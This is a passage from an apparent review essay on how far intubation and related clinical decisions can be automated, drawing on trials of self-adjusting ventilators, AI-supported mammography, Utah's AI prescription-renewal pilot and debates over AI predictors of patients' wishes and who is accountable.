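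Even if none of the trial's 15 patients had a serious complication, the true rate could still be nearly one in five. The trial excludes patients who are severely ill, have a high risk of inhaling stomach contents or have a body mass index above 35. Many of the emergency patients the device is intended for would fall into one of these groups.

### Who does what

The table compares the robots and motorised devices. Gupta and colleagues describe a separate emergency stop. For the other systems, the entries on stopping are inferred from who controls the movement.

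| System | Who or what steers | Who or what advances the tube | Who can stop it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | Operator, by joystick | A person, by hand | Operator | Manikin and 12 patients |
| Wang and colleagues' remote robot | Distant anaesthetist, by joystick | Motor, under the anaesthetist's control | Anaesthetist, while the connection works | 10 pigs |
| Divoscope | Operator, with an AI marker | Motor, under the operator's control | Operator | 5 cadavers |
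| BRIS | Operator, with AI advice | Motor | Operator, or assistant with emergency stop | Manikins |
| REALITI | Operator or software | Not tested | Operator | Manikin |
| Soft device | The shape of the device | User | User | Manikin and cadavers |

In all of these tests, a person had already decided to intubate, and none of the machines chose or gave the drugs. Only Kepler had been used on patients, and a human steered it. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for letting a machine place a tube unsupervised. The evidence for AI help with the airway view is somewhat better, but it comes mainly from simulation.

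### The arrangement for each step

The last table matches each step of intubation to the level of human control that this evidence can support for now. Some entries rest on a lack of evidence. For ventilation, the closest evidence comes from automatic oxygen control. University of Colorado Anschutz's *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial of 300 adults receiving extra oxygen, those on the automatic system spent 85% of the time in their target range, compared with 63% under standard care.

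| Step | Arrangement the evidence supports | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when | Human-in-the-loop: a model may warn, and a doctor examines the patient and decides | For routine use, a randomised trial in which patients do better when doctors see the scores; for less control, proof that waiting for approval does more harm than the errors it prevents |
| Checking the patient's wishes | Human-only control | More accurate survival predictions would not be enough; a reliable search for recorded refusals could justify giving staff that information |
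| Planning for a difficult airway | Human-in-the-loop, with the anaesthetist examining every patient | A large study in which software misses fewer difficult airways than anaesthetists do, including rare conditions |
| Giving the sedative and muscle relaxant | Human-only control of the choice and dose | A trial in which AI dose proposals lead to fewer collapses in blood pressure |
| Placing the tube | A clinician controls the movement, with AI labels as optional help; self-guiding devices only in trials, with an anaesthetist ready to take over | Randomised trials in emergency patients that measure first-pass success, low oxygen and injuries |
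| Confirming its position | A clinician using capnography, with image software only as an extra check | A study with enough misplaced tubes to show how many the software misses, and whether it catches any that capnography does not |
| Ventilating | Human-on-the-loop for narrow adjustments such as oxygen | Trials in ventilated patients that measure survival, complications and time on the ventilator |
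| Removing the tube | Human-only control of the final decision | A trial in which AI advice shortens ventilation without more patients needing a second intubation |

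## Automated systems already used in patient care

No robot yet places breathing tubes in routine care, but once a tube is in, some ventilators can adjust most of their own settings without waiting for approval. In other parts of medicine, software determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take and, in Utah, recommends whether to renew a prescription. The designers of all these systems had to decide what happens when the software can't handle a patient or a reading, and the designers of an intubation machine would have to do the same.

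### A ventilator that adjusts itself

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. It measures the patient's oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide, airway pressure and efforts to breathe. If carbon dioxide is too high or too low, it changes the size and number of breaths. If oxygen saturation leaves its target range, it changes the share of oxygen in the gas or the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.

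The first of these adjustments involves a trade-off, because part of every breath only fills the windpipe and its branches (the dead space), where the blood can't take up oxygen:

useful air per minute = breaths per minute × (size of breath − dead space)

With a dead space of 150 ml, 12 breaths per minute of 500 ml and 20 of 360 ml both supply 4.2 litres of useful air per minute. The faster pattern moves 7.2 litres in total instead of 6, while the slower one stretches the lungs further with each breath. *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the main trial of this ventilator, explains that the ventilator uses two established formulas to find the combination of breathing rate and breath size that takes the least work, and recalculates as the exhaled carbon dioxide changes.

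Clinicians set the limits by choosing a preset for the patient's condition, such as an oxygen saturation of 92–96% for ordinary lungs or 95–99% after a brain injury, and can override it at any time. With the brain injury preset, they also control the pressure between breaths manually. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, limits the machine to 5–12 cm of water for that pressure and 30–100% for oxygen concentration. Staff also compare the carbon dioxide level in exhaled air with the level in a blood test, and adjust the machine's target if the two differ by 5 mmHg or more.

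The ventilator can also reduce its support as the patient recovers, and test whether the patient can breathe with very little help for about 30 minutes. If the patient's breathing weakens or oxygen level falls, the ventilator restores the earlier level of support. These adjustments are under human-on-the-loop control, but a clinician still decides whether to remove the tube.

A faulty measurement is probably the most dangerous kind of failure. Carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, can make an oxygen sensor read too high, and the ventilator would then give less oxygen to a patient who needed more. The trial excluded patients whose sensor readings were unreliable for reasons like this.

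### What the ACTiVE trial found

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Investigators randomly assigned 1,514 adults within an hour of the start of ventilation and analysed 1,201. They asked for consent only after treatment had started, and had to exclude about a fifth of each group because they did not obtain it in writing.

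The main outcome was ventilator-free days, meaning how many of the first 28 days a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counting as zero. The median was 16.7 days with the automated mode and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By day 28, 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the conventional group had died. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator with automation and 2.6 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

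The automated mode seemed to keep patients closer to the recommended settings. In the automated group, 16.0% of patients had severely low oxygen levels, compared with 21.1% in the conventional group, and 14.4% needed rescue treatment such as being turned face down, compared with 20.3%. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the investigators adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Ventilation quality was clearly better in the automated group, but the investigators had enough data to judge it in only 13% of patients.

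The comparison group also received very good care, which may explain why better settings did not shorten treatment. Both groups followed the same rules for sedation and for reducing support, and doctors decided when to remove the tube in both groups. A ward with fewer specialists might benefit more from the machine, but the trial took place in seven well-staffed units, so it cannot show whether that is true.

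The trial doesn't quite establish that automated ventilation is safe, although The Bottom Line concludes that it does. The trial aimed to show that automation was better, according to its protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*. Failing to show this doesn't prove that automated and conventional ventilation are equally safe. The results are compatible with anything from a 14% lower to a 25% higher death rate, and they don't cover patients with a body mass index above 40 or with several nerve and muscle diseases.

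Still, a hospital needs this kind of trial before it lets a machine control more than the oxygen supply. The trial found no clear harm from automating several settings at once while staff could override them.

The stronger argument for the ventilator may be that it saves staff work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, an early randomised study of 24 patients with severe lung injury, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 without it. Counting the machine's own changes, patients had more adjustments in total with the automated mode. In *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, staff could leave the fully automatic mode on for 95% of ventilation time. That study had no randomised comparison, Hamilton Medical gave the hospital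 a grant, and two of the researchers worked for the company by the time the paper came out.

### Insulin pumps and a sedation machine

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller and a pump. Every few minutes the controller predicts the patient's blood sugar and adjusts the flow of insulin. Insulin keeps working for hours after delivery and can't be taken back, so the controller has to track how much is still active in the body. If blood sugar falls, the controller can only reduce or stop the flow, and the patient may have to eat some sugar.

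A clinician chooses the starting settings and reviews the records afterwards. Day to day, the person on the loop is the patient, who gets the alarms and can switch to manual control. If the sensor stops working, the pump typically returns to a preset rate and alerts the patient. When the patient is asleep, the arrangement is closer to that of an implanted defibrillator.

The FDA cleared the first automated insulin controller for type 2 diabetes, SmartAdjust, after a study in which participants' blood sugar control improved and none had a serious complication related to the technology. The study compared participants' results with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention they received during the study.

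Sedasys carried risks closer to those of intubation. Johnson & Johnson sold it for sedating healthy adults with propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. A clinician set the dose, and the machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and responses to simple prompts. It reduced or stopped the drug if the patient became too drowsy. Anaesthetists' organisations opposed it. The company withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the machine was safe.

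Sedasys could rely on stopping the drug as a safety measure because propofol wears off within minutes and patients were supposed to keep breathing on their own. Someone still had to be able to ventilate a patient who stopped breathing. A machine that gave the drugs for intubation would paralyse the patient on purpose, so stopping the pump would barely help.

### Handing control back to a person

The FDA issued guidance on closed-loop devices in 2023. Their designers have to provide a safe fallback, alarms, and a way to hand control back to a person.

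The right fallback depends on the treatment. A sedation pump can stop, but a ventilator has to continue with settings that would keep most patients alive until someone arrives. When a reduction in support fails, INTELLiVENT-ASV returns to the previous level, which is a good fallback because that level worked for the same patient a short time before.

Alarms are harder to design than they look because a machine that compensates well can mask a patient's decline. Suppose a patient's lungs get steadily worse overnight and the ventilator raises the oxygen from 40% to 90% to keep saturation at 94%. A saturation alarm would not sound, and the nurse might learn of the decline only when the ventilator could not raise the oxygen any further. Alarms therefore have to monitor the machine's adjustments as well as the patient's condition.

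The person taking over needs to know which settings the machine was using and why it stopped. ReachMD's *Automating Anesthesia* (2025), a trade summary, lists clear displays of the system's state, a quick way to disengage it and simulator training among the usual safeguards. Training matters more as the machine improves, because a nurse who makes two adjustments rather than 17 over two days gets much less practice.

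### Who read which mammograms in MASAI

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram for the radiologists and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI cleared nobody by itself. The diagnosis was under human-in-the-loop control, although the radiologists could see the AI's marks and so did not always form the first judgment. But no one had to approve the decision to drop the second reading. If the AI gave a low score to an image with a cancer in it, only one radiologist might have spotted the cancer instead of two.

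According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Neither figure shows whether women were better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

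*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers 105,934 women and reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two readers. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept the AI if its rate was at most 20% higher. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI narrowly met that standard, but they do not show that it reduced interval cancers.

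Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a little from missing fewer. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers and missed 82 (interval cancers) in the AI group, against about 260 found and 93 missed in the other. If the AI group had also missed 93, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

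The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89). The investigators present these counts as descriptive only, but the headline about "fewer aggressive breast cancers" doesn't mention that.

The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for many mammograms, but it provides no evidence that AI can replace the remaining radiologist. If a clinic that had adapted to 44% fewer readings switched the software off, it would suddenly need almost 80% more readings to return to two readers, in a specialty that is already short of staff.

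### Images that no specialist sees

Some programs on sale in Europe can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist reading it. IMDRF uses them as its example of conditional autonomy. The software estimates how likely it is that the image contains any abnormality. If the likelihood is low enough, the software issues the report itself. Otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist.

How much work this saves depends on the threshold. Suppose 600 of 1,000 X-rays are normal. If the software reports only the 200 it scores as most likely to be normal, it saves a fifth of the reading and should rarely be wrong. If it reports 500, it saves half, but it must also classify many images with faint or unusual marks. If it reports an abnormal X-ray as normal, the X-ray goes into the patient's record that way, and probably nobody will look at it again until the patient gets worse.

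A hospital can have radiologists check a sample of the cleared images, but the sample has to be large. If one in 1,000 cleared images was cleared wrongly, a check of 100 will find no error about nine times out of ten.

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease divides the work in a similar way. High blood sugar can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both retinas, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or come back for the next routine screening. If the photographs are too poor to assess, the staff retake them or refer the patient to a specialist. No eye specialist looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

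A false alarm sends the patient to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist, who will correct the error. No specialist reviews a missed case, but the disease usually develops slowly, so the clinic has another chance to find it at the next screening. Many of these patients would otherwise not have had their eyes examined at all, so the alternative to the software may be no screening rather than a specialist.

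### UpDoc's insulin instructions

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take (FDA, 2025). Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by voice or text, or connect a glucose meter. The app then gives instructions under a treatment plan that a doctor or other health professional has written.

That plan closely limits what the app can do. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that the professional chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for changing the dose, and what the app should do if blood sugar is too high or too low. Rajiva Gupta notes in the Hindustan Times that the app may also withhold advice or tell patients to seek help. Patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

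UpDoc's maker calls it the first software cleared by the FDA in which patients deal directly with a large language model. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The algorithm always produces the same dose from the same readings and plan, so engineers can test it in the usual way.

The conversation can still introduce errors. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the software records 150, the algorithm will work correctly but base the dose on the wrong number. The maximum dose limits the harm, but a dose below it can still be too high for a patient who has hardly eaten. No clinician approves the individual dose, so only the patient can catch the mistake before the injection.

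The company submitted no clinical study. It showed that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin program. It also supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and professionals could use UpDoc safely. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 trial in which the technology helped patients reach the right insulin dose sooner and improved their blood sugar control. The company was founded three months after the trial, so the version on sale may differ from the one researchers tested.

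The FDA also approved a list of changes the company can make without submitting a new application. The company may change the number of blood sugar readings the app averages, the symptoms it recognises as signs of low blood sugar, and the highest dose a professional can set. Every update must pass a series of tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged, and the company must notify users. A clinic that wants to keep control of the app has to read those notices, because its doctors wrote their plans for the earlier version.

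### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's experiment is useful because the state planned from the start to reduce human review in stages. Doctronic built an AI system that decides whether patients with long-term conditions can have another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug they already take. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its rules and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

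The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name, drug and dose.
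3. The software looks the prescription up in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician.
4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects and other medicines.
5. It either recommends the renewal or refers the patient to a physician.

If the software can't read the label or match the name, it doesn't renew the prescription and gives the patient an email address for technical support. This prevents a wrong renewal but doesn't help a patient who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets.

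*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the AI can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list leaves out many of the riskier drugs, including controlled substances and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, injectable drugs and those for pain and attention deficit disorder.

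The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases for prescription renewals by AI. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, which is human-in-the-loop control. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians review only a random sample. The last two phases are conditional autonomy.

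Accounts of these phases differ. The state's letter suggests that clinicians will review every renewal in the second phase, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%. Becker's reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the Stanford commentary gives 250 patients. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be about 1.2%.

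### Utah's results and the argument over them

Utah published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

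When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two approved, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If the second physicians were right, most of the first physicians' objections were unnecessary, and by the simple error formula their review did more harm than good. But an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than renewing a drug that is damaging the kidneys.

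The method behind the 97% figure also favored the AI. Physicians reviewed a case again only if the first physician had objected, so a mistake the first physician approved would count as a success. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent review, which could check for some of these errors if its reviewers contact patients or see their full records.

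Safety data are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious incidents, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

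The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the patient and check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every case. That is a fair answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases.

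Doctronic's best counterargument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, an AI that always asks about side effects might be more careful than a busy doctor who signs 40 renewals at the end of the day. To consider whether the AI should need the patient's health record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly looks at how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Comparing the AI with current practice is reasonable, but nobody has yet published error rates for Doctronic and for ordinary renewals in similar patients.

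Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands a system after approval with less scrutiny than the original version received, TechTarget reports. Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including some injectable ones, and told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce overly cautious referrals, which physicians put at 31% of the total, but the system could also renew prescriptions for some patients whom it would have been right to refer.

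HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from it, and that in October another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to start treatment for acne. The AI can choose only from eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 within about a week, and at least 10% every month after that. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises, which also start with full review.

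### Whether intubation is similar enough

These systems have three things in common. Each does a narrow task, such as keeping oxygen in a range or renewing an existing drug. Each produces something that people can check against a measurement or a later diagnosis. And each has a defined way to pass a case to a person. The steps of an intubation have these features to very different degrees:

| Step | Is the task narrow? | Does an error soon show up? | Can the machine pass on a hard case? |
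|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when | No | Often never | Yes, if there is time |
| Checking the patient's wishes | No | Often never | Yes, to staff and family |
| Planning for a difficult airway | Fairly | Only during the attempt | Yes |
| Giving the drugs | Fairly | Yes, but after the injection | Only before the injection |
| Placing the tube | Yes | Within a few breaths, with a capnograph | Only to someone who can take over at once |
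| Confirming its position | Yes | Not always, if the reading itself is wrong | Yes, to someone at the bedside |
| Ventilating | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Removing the tube | Fairly | Within hours or days | Yes |

Ventilation suits automation best, which is probably why it is the only one of these steps that machines already do in routine care. The decision to intubate suits it least because a patient who would have recovered without a tube looks much like one who needed it, so mistakes are hard to count. In breast screening, by contrast, a mammogram that the AI scored wrongly may lead to an interval cancer that researchers can count.

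Placing the tube has two of the three features. The task is narrow, and exhaled carbon dioxide gives a fast and fairly reliable check of the result. It lacks the third feature. Software that can't interpret an X-ray leaves it in a queue, and software that can't renew a prescription refers the patient to a doctor later that day. If a robot can't find the windpipe of a paralysed patient, an anaesthetist must take over within seconds, so the hospital can't use the robot to save the anaesthetist's time as Swedish clinics used AI to save radiologists' time.

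The existing systems also exclude difficult cases. UpDoc excludes type 1 diabetes, Doctronic excludes controlled drugs, and ACTiVE left out the most obese patients. An intubation robot could have similar exclusions before planned surgery, where an anaesthetist can choose whom it treats. In an emergency department, the patients who need intubation are often those a cautious manufacturer would exclude, such as patients with blood in the throat or very little oxygen in reserve.

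A hospital might introduce such a robot as in Utah's early phase, with an anaesthetist approving and watching every attempt, as the physicians do with renewals. Utah can move to checking renewals afterwards because a clinician who finds a mistake can usually phone the patient before it does much damage. That later phase would not work for intubation, because an anaesthetist who found the next morning that the robot had put a tube in the gullet would be too late to help that patient and could only protect later ones.

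## Decisions reserved for humans

Many people think humans should keep some decisions however accurate the software becomes. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, calls the limits around such decisions "ethical redlines". By contrast, an anaesthetist has to watch an intubating robot because it might fail, so a more reliable robot would weaken the reason for watching it.

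AI gives advice when the people making a decision may use or ignore its output, and it has authority when its output takes effect or binds them. A ban on AI authority would still allow AI advice, and therefore a human-in-the-loop arrangement. Human-only control also excludes AI recommendations, so anyone who argues for it needs a reason to reject AI advice. Such a reason is harder to find than a reason to reject AI authority.

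### Four decisions about a ventilator

Suppose an 81-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department barely breathing and unable to speak. Her daughter remembers her saying that she never wanted "to end up on a machine", but nobody can find a written refusal. The doctor has a few minutes to decide. If he intubates her and a refusal turns up the next day, he can remove the tube, though she will have had treatment she did not want. If he does not intubate her and the daughter misunderstood, her mother will die. Doubt about her wishes is therefore a reason to intubate first and ask more questions afterwards.

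The remark is also hard to interpret. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as equal to or worse than death. But someone who dreads living on a ventilator might well accept one for three days during pneumonia.

Two weeks later she is still on the ventilator, and her doctors expect her never to wake. If they withdraw it, she will probably die, unlike a patient who has the tube removed after recovering. The family and staff can spend days on the decision. If she dies after withdrawal, they will never learn whether the forecast was right, because her death will seem to confirm it.

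In a shortage, a hospital may have one ventilator left and two patients who need it. Both may want treatment, and both might benefit.

The last decision reserved for humans is whether a patient's consent to intubation is valid. A man with failing lungs who is still awake may nod when a doctor asks whether she may sedate him and insert a tube. She then has to judge whether he understood her, whether lack of oxygen has clouded his thinking, and whether he felt free to say no.

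### Choices that depend on the patient's values

One argument for keeping AI out of these decisions runs as follows:

1. The right choice depends on what the patient values, as well as on what is likely to happen.
2. AI cannot establish what the patient values.
3. So people should make the choice without AI.

The first premise is plainly true of decisions to refuse or withdraw treatment. If the woman has a 20% chance of living at home again, people in her position would differ on whether to take that chance.

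The second premise is weaker, because AI might be able to reconstruct a patient's values, and the people who do it now are not very good at it. Most American states direct doctors to a representative, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their representatives guessed the answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patient had picked did no better than next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse than either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

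Shalowitz and colleagues found that talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve the guesses. The dementia review includes two small studies in which talking about those wishes, or hearing the patient discuss their values, did help, so families still have some reason to have the conversation.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise do not. In the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average, the rule matched 78.5% of patients' choices and the patients' representatives, who knew them, matched 78.4%.

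Later researchers have tried to improve on it with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It tested one model based on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on fuller information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That figure means little without a baseline, because if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

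*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more individual tool. A language model would be trained further on a patient's own emails, records, interviews or questionnaires, then asked what that patient would choose. The team has not yet finished a prototype. Their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), cites a study of 1,052 people who each gave a two-hour interview. Models that used the interviews predicted participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

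The survey covered social attitudes, not ventilators. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also points out that the researchers gave the model each transcript directly, whereas the proposed tool would be trained on years of messages. She expects training to be less accurate.

Marchegiani's main objection is that the model is either unnecessary or can mislead. If the patient's messages contain a clear statement about treatment, the family can read it, with its date and context, and tell whether the patient was joking. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in other people's writing but phrased much as the patient might have phrased it. A grieving relative could easily mistake this for evidence of the patient's wishes. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the messages for relevant statements and show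 them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The next of kin would then decide with the doctors.

The dilemma leaves out the case where a patient's messages contain many weak clues but nothing conclusive. A model might combine these clues better than a tired family could, but nobody has shown that it can, and a quotation has the advantage that people can check it. Retrieval is also risky, because if a search finds nothing, staff may conclude that the patient never refused treatment, when the refusal could be in a drawer at home.

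Medical records are an unreliable source for either kind of tool. In one of the reviewed studies, which looked at very old patients, the orders in the record matched what patients had said they wanted only 30.2% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust of hospitals. A model trained on those orders could mistake that mistrust for a wish for more treatment.

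People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, and concludes that a prediction should inform the decision but not settle it. Relatives who rely on an old conversation can miss such changes too.

The values argument gives clinicians no reason to ignore a signed refusal found by an AI search. It rules out AI authority, at least at today's accuracy, but leaves room for advice that people can check. Earp and colleagues want only such advice, from an optional tool, with the medical team and the family still responsible for the decision.

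In practice, though, people can come to treat advice as authoritative. Earp and colleagues cite critics who fear that a family facing a dreadful choice will find it hard to resist a numerical answer. Showing the patient's own words seems safer than showing "83% likely to refuse". Ordinary treatment recommendations can also contain value judgments, which are harder to see. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond to a patient's stated preferences. Two hospitals with different software might therefore get different advice about the same patient without knowing why.

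The argument can even support giving an AI authority over the decision. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they want a representative or a predictor to decide for them. If the woman had chosen the predictor, respect for her values would be a reason to follow it, even if her daughter objected.

If two patients both want the last ventilator, their wishes can't settle who gets it. The decision depends on public values, and a community has to choose whether to favour the patient more likely to survive, the younger one or the one who arrived first. Once people have agreed on a rule, software could help apply it by estimating each patient's chance of survival. But if the estimates are 61% and 58%, the difference may be smaller than the model's error, so the rule also has to define what counts as a tie.

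If the patient is still awake, the doctor has to ask him what he wants, even if a model could predict his choice with 99% accuracy. Her own guess would not be enough either, so the decision belongs to the patient rather than to humans in general. AI could translate the explanation or suggest questions that test whether he understood it. Judging his capacity to decide is harder to delegate to AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on standardised written cases, in which someone has already recorded the relevant observations. At the bedside, the doctor has to make those observations herself, such as noticing that the patient nods at every question.

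### Someone to answer for the decision

A different argument concerns responsibility:

1. Someone must be answerable for a decision that could end a life.
2. Software cannot be answerable.
3. So a human must make the decision.

Being answerable for a decision includes explaining it to the family and facing the consequences if it was wrong. As *An Expanded Framework* points out, a patient harmed by a doctor can sue, professional bodies can discipline the doctor, and in extreme cases prosecutors can bring charges. These consequences would have little effect on a program, even one that passed every medical examination.

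The conclusion goes further than the premises, which require only that some person or organisation be accountable for a decision. That need not be the doctor at the bedside, or whoever makes the decision. For example, nobody approves each change a self-adjusting ventilator makes, but a hospital can be accountable for using the machine and a manufacturer for its defects.

Requiring a doctor to review an AI tool's output may make the division of responsibility less fair. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues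 argue that review by clinicians shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from its developers to doctors who are already short of time.

Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nominal decision-maker takes the blame for an error they had little chance of preventing. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) similarly describes much human oversight in health care as symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to a quick approval. The experiments on how well clinicians catch AI errors give both papers some support.

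Suppose software estimates the 81-year-old's chance of waking at under 1% and recommends withdrawing ventilation. A doctor who agrees signs a form, but one who disagrees has to justify keeping an intensive care bed occupied. If the software had used another patient's scan by mistake, the doctor who signed might be blamed even though nothing on the screen showed the error.

The best reply is that the problem is giving people responsibility without power. A hospital can give the doctor time to examine the patient and read the scan herself, make disagreeing with the software as easy as agreeing, and keep a record of what the software displayed. Its contract can make the supplier pay for errors that a careful doctor could not have seen. Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who runs a large medical company, takes a similar view in *AI could transform healthcare for the better* (Tom's Guide)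 and divides accountability between doctors, health organisations and technology companies. Unless that division is settled in advance, each can blame the other two.

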